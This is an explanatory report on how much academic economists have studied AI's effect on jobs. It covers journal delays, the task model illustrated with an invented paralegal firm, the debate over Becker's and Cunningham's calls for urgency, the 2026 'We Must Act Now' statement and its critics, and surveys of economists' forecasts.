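# How much academic economics has studied AI's effect on jobs, and what the gap means for policy

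## How economists study technology and jobs

Labour economists study work, wages and unemployment, and one of their oldest questions is how new machines affect them. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, their research on new technology has mostly been about artificial intelligence (AI). University economists have since produced a small but fast-growing body of research on AI and jobs, and people disagree about whether its small size amounts to neglect. Knowing how academic economists work makes that disagreement easier to follow.

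In this report, academic economics means research by economists at universities. AI companies, consulting firms, central banks, government agencies and think tanks also publish research on AI and jobs, but under different rules.

### From working paper to journal

An academic study usually appears twice, first as a working paper and then as a journal article. A working paper is a complete draft that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The best-known series in the United States comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private network of mostly university economists. The NBER warns on the cover of one such paper, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson's *Publishing Economics* (2021), that it circulates these papers for discussion and that they have not been peer-reviewed. The authors then submit the paper to a journal, whose editors send it to referees, other specialists who recommend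 rejection, revision or acceptance.

That draft is about how long the second step takes. The version revised for a journal, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), covers articles that leading economics journals published in 2012 and 2013. These took more than two years on average from submission to acceptance, compared with slightly over one year in three leading political science and psychology journals and about six months in two leading natural science journals. By 2020 the economics average had risen a little. The typical article went through three rounds of submission, nearly a quarter went through at least four, and the slowest took seven years and five months. Much of the delay came while authors had their papers for revision, which lasted about ten months for papers of middling speed and 26 months for the slowest tenth.

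At that pace, a paper on ChatGPT submitted to a leading journal in the spring of 2023 would have been accepted around the middle of 2025. Specialists would have read the working paper long before then. But Hadavand and colleagues doubt that working papers make up for much of the delay, because other scholars, university administrators and journalists give them less weight, and there are so many that readers struggle to keep up.

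Five economics journals matter far more than the rest: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and *Econometrica*. They accept about six percent of submissions. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) followed the careers of economists at the 35 highest-ranked US departments to see how much these journals count towards tenure, the permanent post that young academics must win to stay in their department. Economists with three articles in the top five received tenure at a 370 percent higher rate than those who had published a similar amount but none of it there, according to a summary by CEHD, Heckman's research centre at the University of Chicago.

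Some of that gap could reflect talent that a publication count misses. Heckman and Moktan also compared economists whose work drew similar numbers of citations, and the advantage remained. The American Economic Association's *The tyranny of the top five* (2020) reports that, in their data, a little-cited author with two top-five papers has a better chance of tenure than a highly cited author with none. Heckman and Moktan worry that young economists will drop good ideas or avoid large data-gathering projects if the result would not suit a top-five journal.

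### The preference for evidence of cause

The kind of work that suits those journals has changed over the past thirty years. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) used a language model to extract the claims from 44,852 working papers. The share of claims supported by a method designed to separate cause from coincidence, such as a randomised experiment, rose from 7.7 percent in 1990 to 31.7 percent in 2020. Papers with twice as many such claims were 1.36 percentage points more likely to reach a top-five journal, against a base rate of 11.35 percent. Claims without that kind of support brought little or no advantage. The link with publication is a correlation, and it depends on the model's reading of the papers, though Garg and Fetzer checked parts of that reading against papers that experts had coded by hand.

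The most popular of these methods is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to half of its call centres, and calls per hour rise from ten to thirteen there and from ten to eleven in the other half. An economist would attribute two of the three extra calls to the assistant, assuming that all the centres would otherwise have changed by the same amount. By 2023 a fifth of the papers in Garg and Fetzer's collection used the method. Methods of this kind are most common in applied microeconomics, the broad area that includes the study of jobs. *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2024) finds that about 55 percent of recent NBER papers in that area mention an experimental or similar method, compared with a little over 30 percent in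 macroeconomics and related fields.

All this makes findings about the past more trustworthy. But a difference-in-differences study needs an event that has already happened, data from before and after it, and a group that the event didn't affect. ChatGPT reached most of the world at once, while interest rates and remote work were also changing, so a clean comparison group is hard to find. Economists can't run such a study on next year's AI systems, so they have to rely on theory or forecasts to predict the effects, which seems a riskier choice for someone without tenure.

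### The task model

Most of that theory starts from the task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), compares production to a car assembly line. Welding the chassis is no substitute for fitting the brakes, so every task still needs doing, but technology changes who or what does it.

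Take paralegals, who assist lawyers. The US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, lists fourteen tasks for them. Five are enough here: researching statutes and past decisions, drafting documents, meeting clients, organising exhibits for trial, and filing papers with the court. Imagine a law firm with ten paralegals who each work 40 hours a week. They handle 20 cases a week, and each case takes four hours of each task, or 20 hours in all. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

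Now an AI tool takes over the research and drafting. Each case needs only 12 hours of paralegal time, so 20 cases need 240 hours and six paralegals can do the work of ten, an effect economists call displacement.

But each case now costs the firm less. If the firm lowers its fees and its caseload grows to 30 a week, it needs 360 paralegal hours, or nine paralegals. How much demand grows depends on the product. As people get richer, they buy a lot more health care but not many more fridges. Demand growth also depends on how much of the saving reaches the customer. A paralegal's time is only part of a legal bill, so the fee may not fall by much.

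The third force is new tasks. If someone has to spend two hours per case checking the tool's drafts for mistakes, thirty cases now take 420 hours, and the firm needs slightly more paralegals than it started with. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this reinstatement.

Different assumptions reverse the result. If the tool is barely cheaper than the paralegals, fees hardly move and the firm ends up with 21 cases, then it needs only a little over seven people, even with the checking. Economists call this "so-so automation", meaning technology that is good enough to displace workers but doesn't cut costs enough to bring in much new business. The task model alone therefore can't predict whether employment will rise or fall, so economists have to measure the effect. Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of employment over the three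 decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Pay can move differently from employment. If a machine takes over the tasks that required training, more people can do the remaining work and wages tend to fall. If it takes over the easy tasks, the job requires more expertise and wages tend to rise. The paralegals in our example, left with exhibits and filing, might keep their jobs at lower pay, unless the checking turns out to be the hard part of the job.

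The official forecast for real paralegals shows how uncertain the sum is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page of August 2025 warned that AI may reduce demand by speeding up research and document preparation. It nonetheless projected 376,800 jobs in 2034, almost exactly the 376,200 of 2024. (The bureau has since moved on to a newer set of projections.)

The model has known weaknesses. Its basic version compares the economy before and after a change but skips the transition, so displaced workers move straight into other work without a period of unemployment. Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, a guide from the think tank Equitable Growth, adds that a list of tasks misses how the parts of a job affect each other. The model also doesn't predict which tasks machines can do. Economists have to supply that list, which is a large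 gap when the technology improves every few months.

### The basic vocabulary

*Exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Two of our paralegal's five tasks are exposed, even if the firm has never bought an AI tool. In 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics ranked occupations by exposure and put web developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed group, TechInformed reported. The ranking does not predict which jobs will disappear.

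*Adoption* means actual use. The firm adopts AI when its paralegals start drafting with it. An exposed occupation may adopt AI slowly because of cost, law or habit, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for leaving out these factors.

*Capability growth* is improvement in what AI systems can do. If a new version could also interview clients, for example, the paralegal's exposed tasks would rise from two to three. *Diffusion* is the spread of existing systems, as when a small-town practice buys the tool that big-city firms have had for two years. Either can change jobs, and a study of diffusion will not reveal much about capability growth.

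*Transformative AI* means AI that can do most human work, or change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One example would be a system that could do all five paralegal tasks, the lawyer's work and most other jobs. Leading AI companies openly aim to build something like it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, quote OpenAI's stated goal of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

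The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly survey of US households that the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. A 23-year-old graduate counts as unemployed if she tells the interviewer that she has no job, is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. Much of the debate about AI and young workers is about data from this survey.

### From computers to ChatGPT

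Modern research on technology and jobs began in the 1990s, when economists linked the widening pay gap between more and less educated workers to computers, which made educated workers more productive. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a more precise account, arguing that computers replace people in routine tasks because those tasks can be written down as explicit rules. In the 2010s Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the task model in its present form and studied industrial robots.

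The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. The organisers thought of AI mainly as a way to make predictions cheaper, such as Amazon's guesses about what a customer will buy next. *The Economics of AI Today*, an essay in The Gradient about the third conference, complained that the papers mostly treated AI as a shock from outside the economy, and that few if any examined what drives progress in AI itself. This complaint has since become more common.

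The release of ChatGPT was followed by a surge of papers, and it also unsettled the older theory. Systems that learn from examples can take on tasks for which nobody could write down the rules, such as drafting a legal brief, so the distinction between routine and non-routine work no longer shows which jobs machines can affect. Research from before the surge quickly became outdated. Chanoi points to a working paper in which firms investing in AI hired more junior workers. Its data ended in 2018, and two teams using data from after ChatGPT's release found the opposite.

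Critics think economists have neglected AI's effect on jobs, while others consider the profession's pace reasonable for work that has to be right. Part of the dispute is about how many economists and papers address the subject, but counting them is not enough to resolve it. It also matters which questions the papers take up, and whether exposure scores, experiments and the task model can keep up with systems that change faster than a journal can review a paper. The best test case is the first jobs of recent graduates in their early or mid twenties, because hiring there has been weak and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI. How much any neglect matters depends on whether governments would decide anything differently if they had the missing research.

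## The case that economists have neglected AI

The bluntest critics of academic economics on AI trained in the field and left. Joel Becker, for example, now works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In *Economists, mobilize*, he compares talking to economists about AI with landing at Heathrow in March 2020, when his family laughed at him for flying home in gloves and a mask.

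His argument has three steps, which he takes from his colleague Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI. First, there is a substantial chance, more than 10 percent, that AI will outperform humans at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Second, that would be an unprecedented shock to society. Third, economists should therefore treat the prospect as urgently as they would a world war or COVID.

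Becker doubts that many economists would reject any of this if they thought about it, and he says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who agree in private. He complains that they don't act on what they believe.

### Becker's three steps

To support the 10 percent figure, Becker points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to replace human cognitive work, and that every trend in capabilities he looks at is holding steady or speeding up. He also relies on forecasters who have studied the question longest and have, in his view, impressive records. A company's ambition is weak evidence that it will succeed, and people who spend years thinking about superhuman AI are probably more likely than others to expect it soon. The trends are better evidence. An economist who rejects this step also has to be at least 90 percent sure that AI won't get there in ten years, which is a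 lot of confidence to have about any technology.

Cunningham (2026) works out the economics of the shock himself in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and treats each AGI system as an extra worker. He assumes that there are 100 million of them at first, roughly the number of high-end AI chips he expects to exist by 2030, that they are all in the United States, and that their number doubles every year. The country has about 170 million human workers, so after four doublings AGI systems outnumber them by more than nine to one, and the total workforce nearly doubles each year from then on.

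In the textbook formula for national output, where labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by about 60% (2 to the power of two-thirds is about 1.6). Cunningham's draft puts the increase at a third, which is too low. The extra output pays for more buildings and equipment, research speeds up, and before long the economy roughly doubles every year until it runs short of land, energy or minerals.

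Output could grow a lot even if firms take decades to adopt new technology, as the usual reply holds. Cunningham supposes that firms close only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, so that closing half of any gap would take 20 years. After five doublings, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 percent of a gap that size adds more than the entire original economy in a single year.

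The argument is weaker at an earlier step, because the calculation needs machines that can do everything, while the 10 percent chance covers only non-physical tasks. If AI took over four of the five tasks done by the law firm's ten paralegals, but someone still had to organise the trial exhibits by hand, each case would need four hours of paralegal time instead of 20. The ten could then handle 100 cases a week instead of 20, but no more until a machine could organise exhibits too. Cunningham answers that an economy with such a bottleneck hasn't reached AGI yet. That is fair, but then the AI to which he and Becker give a 10 percent chance would cause a smaller shock than the AI in his calculation. The shock could still be larger than any that labour economists have studied.

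Becker wants economists to ask how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might follow, and how governments should respond. He thinks the field is so shallow that newcomers could quickly do leading work, and he admits that METR's own studies fall "embarrassingly short" of what is needed. His suggestions include randomised trials of AI on real technical work and repeated surveys of how much AI helps technical workers.

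Becker considers studies of "yesterday's AI", by contrast, "very much not first-order". He cares about labour markets and the spread of AI mainly because they could affect how much the AI companies can produce. Taken literally, his advice might lead a labour economist to stop studying employment. His essay therefore makes a strong case that economists have neglected AI, but a rather weak one that they have neglected its effect on jobs.

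He also wants economists to start a preference cascade, in which each person who voices an unpopular view makes it easier for others who privately share it to do the same. Colleagues may take the early speakers for cranks, but Becker thinks speaking up is worth that risk. The risk is greater for someone without tenure. By his account, many of the most influential economists of AI have more or less left academia, and The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* also placed most of its subjects outside universities. Becker asks readers to imagine the same being true of monetary policy.

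### The workshop of September 2025

Cunningham saw some of this reluctance at the NBER's September 2025 workshop on the economics of transformative AI. The organisers themselves took the subject seriously. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens the resulting volume, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that leading AI laboratories are converging on a prediction that AI could match or exceed human abilities in virtually every domain within a decade, though the three economists call such predictions uncertain.

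Even so, Cunningham says about half the papers dealt with existing AI systems. Participants gave him several reasons for avoiding the hypothetical case, including the fear of looking credulous.

One person's impression of one meeting is weak evidence about a whole profession. But people who attend a workshop on transformative AI are presumably more willing to discuss it than their colleagues, so the profession as a whole probably discusses it less. A kinder reading is that economists focus on existing AI because it comes with data, and journals reward papers that use data to separate cause from coincidence.

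The following month, Cunningham (2025) argued in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that data on AI is of limited use to economists without theories of how AI's abilities and use will change. Economists gather plenty of data but have few such theories, he argued, as if scientists in early 2020 had collected COVID samples while nobody studied how epidemics spread. A government deciding on a lockdown at that time needed a clear idea of what would happen without one. He also complained that most academic forecasts assume that AI will not improve. As a cheap remedy, he proposed sponsoring a couple of dozen graduate students to write explicit five-page forecasts and giving prizes for the best.

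### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Cunningham and the three economists who introduced the workshop volume published *We Must Act Now*, an 88-word statement. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now, they argued, both to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build whatever is needed "to steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

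The four organisers are Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Cunningham. Korinek is on leave to head Anthropic's Transformative AI Economic Studies team, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) by the day of its release. The laureates included Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder. Within days the total was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* noted the signatories' wide political range, from Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

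There are three reasons not to read too much into the number of signatories. The economist David Henderson notes in *This is something* that some are students. Some also have a commercial interest in the belief that AI will soon be very powerful. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists OpenAI's finance chief and a co-founder of Anthropic. Finally, the wording is hedged with "may" and "could", so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign. Cowen signed, for example, though Cunningham's draft names him among those who seem to think that even AGI wouldn't change the world radically.

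That breadth still supports the critics on one point. In the announcement, Brynjolfsson said that AI capabilities "are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications". This charge is much milder than Becker's, and many economists, including some who doubt the dramatic scenarios, endorsed the need for more understanding.

### The objections

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, denies that economists have neglected AI. On a Cato Institute podcast, he described an enormous outpouring of papers on what AI might do and said the Stanford lab behind the statement produces nothing else. He sees no market failure holding the research back and suspected a request for subsidies.

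He also doubts that more papers would help. He said economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and cited their attempts to estimate the cost of climate change a century ahead, which he considers very poor work. Counting papers can show whether the outpouring is large. His second point is more serious, because if economists can't say anything reliable about a technology before it arrives, more effort would be wasted even if hardly anyone were working on it.

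Cochrane wants governments to wait for evidence and respond to problems as they appear. He pointed to 4.1 percent unemployment and to centuries of inventions after which displaced workers found other things to do. He thinks economists who want regulation should first identify a market failure, then show that the regulation would fix it.

Most of the other criticism was about the call to steer AI. The economist and blogger Noah Smith refused to sign because the organisers had proposed no actual policy, and he didn't want to endorse whatever they proposed later. He also thinks steering is impossible, because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. As an example, he cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who forecast that machines would soon make radiologists obsolete, but hiring and pay for radiologists then rose.

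In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, a long-time co-author of Brynjolfsson's, also objected to steering, and to putting the risks before the benefits. He rewrote the text, replacing the guardrails with an ability to respond quickly to whatever AI brings and strengthening the opening claim from "may become" to "is likely to become". Unlike Cochrane, McAfee accepts the part of the statement about research, and his version keeps the demand that economists act now to understand transformative AI. He and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps organisations understand how AI is transforming them, so he has some stake in the subject.

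The organisers had already answered the advice to wait. Korinek said in the announcement that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, that AI may allow only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Acemoglu defended steering in an X post quoted by Axios, arguing that AI companies' pursuit of AGI is already "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", so a government that does nothing accepts the direction they have chosen. Neither reply includes a policy, and the lack of one was Smith's complaint. Korinek's argument also depends on AI moving quickly, because a government with decades to react loses little by waiting for better evidence.

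### Economists who changed their minds

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that economists who used to dismiss AI's threat to jobs had begun to take it seriously (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026). Alex Imas of the University of Chicago had been fairly sceptical of ChatGPT because it made too many mistakes for professional work. After OpenAI released a model in late 2024 that could reason through a problem step by step, he began to think of AI as "potentially an industrial revolution-scale event".

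For others the change came in the months before the article, with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, realised she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research, work she had done herself early in her career.

Cunningham made a similar admission the same month, writing that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can.

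Acemoglu's shift is smaller. He is the best-known sceptic of large economic effects from AI, and he still doubts that it will move as fast as its promoters expect. But *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. If AI does to office work what robots did to factories, only faster, the result "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods", Acemoglu told the New York Times, as quoted in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. In a post that Smith quotes, Acemoglu says that he would not have signed the original text, that he helped to revise it, and that he has argued for redirecting AI for over a decade, so his signature does not simply reflect a change of mind.

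Imas and Kinder were responding to the technology, since the employment figures had hardly changed. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, but that it was coming. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab thinks this kind of reasoning focuses too much on what the technology can do. Hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital, and companies embraced video calls only when the pandemic forced them to.

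An article about economists who changed their minds will naturally quote such economists, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. Surveys suggest that most economists' views have changed less. In one survey described in the same article, most economists expected growth to speed up slightly as AI improves, without departing much from past trends. They thought rapid AI progress was unlikely but plausible, and expected that if it happened, inequality would rise and millions of jobs would be lost. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to have no net effect on jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to a Platformer passage reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

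The economists' answers about rapid progress fit Becker's argument fairly well. They accept that a very large shock is possible and that it would destroy millions of jobs, though they may not put its probability above 10 percent.

### If progress slows

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the 10 percent chance would shrink to almost nothing, and the case for wartime urgency would disappear. Cunningham's calculation would still describe what AGI would do. Becker's favourite questions, about how fast AI might improve itself, would be much less interesting.

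There would still be a case for studying jobs. Nearly one in five US companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Census Bureau figures in the New York Times article, and in some industries the rate was twice as high. Those companies would keep reorganizing work around the tools for years, and some of their employees would be worse off. The applied studies that Becker puts second would then be the most useful research available. The two years that a leading journal takes to accept an article would also do less harm, because people would still be using the AI the article described.

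Fast progress makes such studies go out of date sooner, but it also makes the condition of workers more important. Imas told the New York Times that slow change leaves time for new roles to appear, while with fast change "you can get really wacky things start happening". When change is fast, older workers can't finish their careers before it reaches them, and if it is also broad, there are few other industries to move to. Becker may be right that the AI companies' productive capacity matters most in the long run, but a government with a million newly unemployed office workers would still want to know what helps them.

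Becker's comparison with COVID also holds only if research done in advance would be good, which no forecast of AI can show. Epidemiologists had models of contagion long before 2020 and could fit them to new data within weeks. Economists have the task model, which doesn't predict which tasks machines will be able to do. Becker grants that some of the economics papers on COVID "weren't great", but he thinks the decision to treat COVID as urgent had to come first. Cochrane would say that economists treated climate change as urgent too, and that the results were still bad.

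They may both be right, but about different questions. Economists probably can't say when AGI will arrive or what wages will be ten years later, but they can work out now which data would show mass displacement early. They can also work out how many of the people affected would qualify for unemployment insurance, which currently excludes many new graduates. That work would be useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

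## The case that the profession's pace is reasonable

Cochrane advises waiting for evidence, and economists have fairly good reasons not to treat AI as an emergency. Earlier predictions of mass unemployment were wrong. Nobody has data on an economy that AI has transformed, and most firms don't yet use AI. Some economists also think that plenty of their colleagues already work on the subject.

### Earlier predictions of mass unemployment

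The BBC made Becker's complaint in 1978, when it devoted an episode of its science programme *Horizon* to the microprocessor. It advertised the episode with a driverless tractor and a warehouse without staff, warned that the chip would eliminate millions of jobs, and asked "why is nobody talking about it?", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

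John Maynard Keynes also overestimated how much work machines would take over, predicting that people would by now work 15 hours a week. Chandar (2025) explains in *AI and Labor Markets* that Keynes was wrong because technology cut demand for some occupations but raised it for others and created new kinds of work, so employment stayed fairly stable for decades while real wages rose. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, made a stronger claim in March 2024, saying "There's no technology I'm aware of that ever reduced employment on net" (quoted in Axios, *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies*, 2024).

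Economists also have a good record of judging how quickly new technologies take effect. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts said the internet had overturned the old rules of business. Economists replied that steam, electricity and personal computers had taken decades to have a large effect, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says they were "basically right" (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology). Economists who expect AI to take as long are applying a rule that held for the internet.

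But Daly was talking about total employment, which can hold up while many workers do badly. In a Wall Street Journal survey described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the economist Michael Strain pointed out that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution. Some workers who lost their trades in those years may have died before wages recovered.

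The task model also explains why the pattern could break. Employment recovers partly because people take on new tasks, as the law firm's paralegals did when they began checking the AI tool's drafts. If a later tool could check the drafts too, the firm would need only nine paralegals instead of ten and a half. Earlier machines left people with an advantage in most new tasks, but Chandar considers it an open question whether AI will.

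Most economists seem to accept that AI's effect on jobs is an open question. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, with each answer weighted by the economist's confidence in it. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that past innovations hadn't raised unemployment but that "this time could be different."

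### Why careful studies come late

Economists can't use employment data to measure the effects of a tool that firms haven't adopted. The minority of firms that already use AI probably differ from the rest, so what happens to their workers may not happen elsewhere. Earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies. Even a solid finding about AI's effect today is therefore weak evidence of its effect later.

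Rushing also carries the risk of taking companies' claims about AI at face value when they have reasons to exaggerate. The Brookings review notes that a chief executive would rather blame layoffs on AI than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Windfall Trust reports that employers attributed about 40 percent of their layoffs in May 2026 to AI, up from 4.5 percent in all of 2025, yet total payrolls grew that month. The economist Jason Furman judged AI's overall effect on employment "small to zero".

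Central bankers have also asked for patience. In a speech that the Philadelphia Fed (2026) published in March, the speaker compared a future in which AI temporarily raises productivity with one in which it permanently raises productivity growth, and said that telling such scenarios apart with confidence would probably take years.

This is a good argument for waiting before drawing conclusions about AI's effect on jobs. But journal delays add to the wait, and the Brookings review itself warns that AI is improving so quickly that even robust conclusions could soon be obsolete. If economists wait for firms to adopt one generation of AI, they could end up studying it just as firms replace it.

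Some useful research doesn't depend on AI adoption. The review recommends studying how workers fared in earlier disruptions, such as the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, which did far more damage in some places than in others. Economists already have the data for that.

### The Dallas Fed's scenarios

The lack of data is a bigger obstacle to studying transformative AI. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots four possible paths for US output per person up to 2050. Output per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. One path continues that trend. On another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which leaves output per person about 3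 percent, or a few thousand dollars, above trend in 2050.

The other two show what the field calls a singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines can produce everything, scarcity ends and the line shoots upwards. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and called the extra 0.3 points, the lowest figure in a Goldman Sachs range, a more reasonable guess. The bank's median estimate, 1.5 points a year, would leave output per person roughly 16 percent above trend after ten years. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objected to Wynne and Derr drawing the two extreme lines at all, since they weren't based on a model.

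Some defenders of the profession go further and say that economics has little to add about any of these futures. Economics is mainly about how people allocate scarce things, so it would have nothing to study if everyone were dead. If machines ended scarcity, most of the theory would no longer apply, and there is no data from which to build a better one. If AI only raises growth a little, existing theory is enough. On this view, economists leave the extremes alone because any model of them would be a guess. Published forecasts lend this some support. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, too wide a range to be much help to a finance minister.

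The argument works for extinction but is much weaker for abundance, because some people would own the machines and others wouldn't. Suppose a paralegal earns $30 an hour and an AI system learns to do all five of her tasks for $2 an hour (both figures are invented). No firm will then pay her much more than $2 an hour. The country is richer because legal work has become cheap, but she is poorer unless she owns shares, has a pension or receives money from the government. Economists can study this without data from the future, and some have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 model by Korinek in which output can grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income.

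Economists can study the transition too. If abundance took fifteen years to arrive, the paralegal would still have to pay rent in the meantime. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and transition dynamics among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Chandar wants models that economists can fit to current data and then use to simulate different policies. Such models would still rest on assumptions about AI that nobody can check yet, but a government could use them to see which policies work under several different assumptions.

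Some economists have also modelled the transition to transformative AI, and their results support the case for patience. Charles Jones of Stanford thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its abilities to keep growing very quickly. But he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links", tasks that hold up everything else until a machine can do them, such as organising trial exhibits, which someone at the law firm still had to do by hand.

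Jones's work also suggests that economists can say something useful about the extreme case. If weak links hold back AI's effects for as long as he expects, governments have decades to prepare. If firms overcome those weak links sooner, governments have much less time. Economists can study how quickly firms are overcoming them now.

### Is the subject already crowded?

Chandar, a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that some economists think AI's effect on work is too crowded a subject, with little interesting left to say. Some evidence supports them. AI was by far the hottest topic at the American economists' annual meeting in January 2025, according to Michigan Public's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). One March 2026 issue of RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's selection of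 new working papers, lists sixteen papers. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that trials, natural experiments and surveys now cover customer support, software, legal analysis, writing and education, and that the popular debate had gone beyond that evidence.

A young economist has to consider how many others are studying the same topic. If five teams are studying the same payroll records, the team with the best data will probably publish first, and a top journal may not want the other four papers.

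But economists study some questions more than others. The sixteen papers include one on how people respond when an AI judges their work, one on managing workers who label data for AI systems and one on whether AI erodes human knowledge. These are reasonable subjects, but we learn little from them about who will have a job in 2030. Brookings warns of a "streetlamp bias", meaning that researchers study questions with good data and neglect others, which can leave some questions with almost no research.

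Chandar disagrees with the colleagues he describes, and writes that the mismatch between supply and demand for this research is "unlike anything I have seen". He makes his living from the subject, so he is hardly neutral. But he lists more than a dozen specific things economists don't know, which a sceptic could check.

### What economists expect from AI

Economists might also be calm because they don't believe AI will get much better. We can check this with a survey by Karger and colleagues, who include researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

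The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, so the answers are probably more considered than those in a newspaper poll. But only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. They also tried to recruit Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are among the 69.

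Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance programmer, customer service agent and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

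The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone had adopted it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario about a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent.

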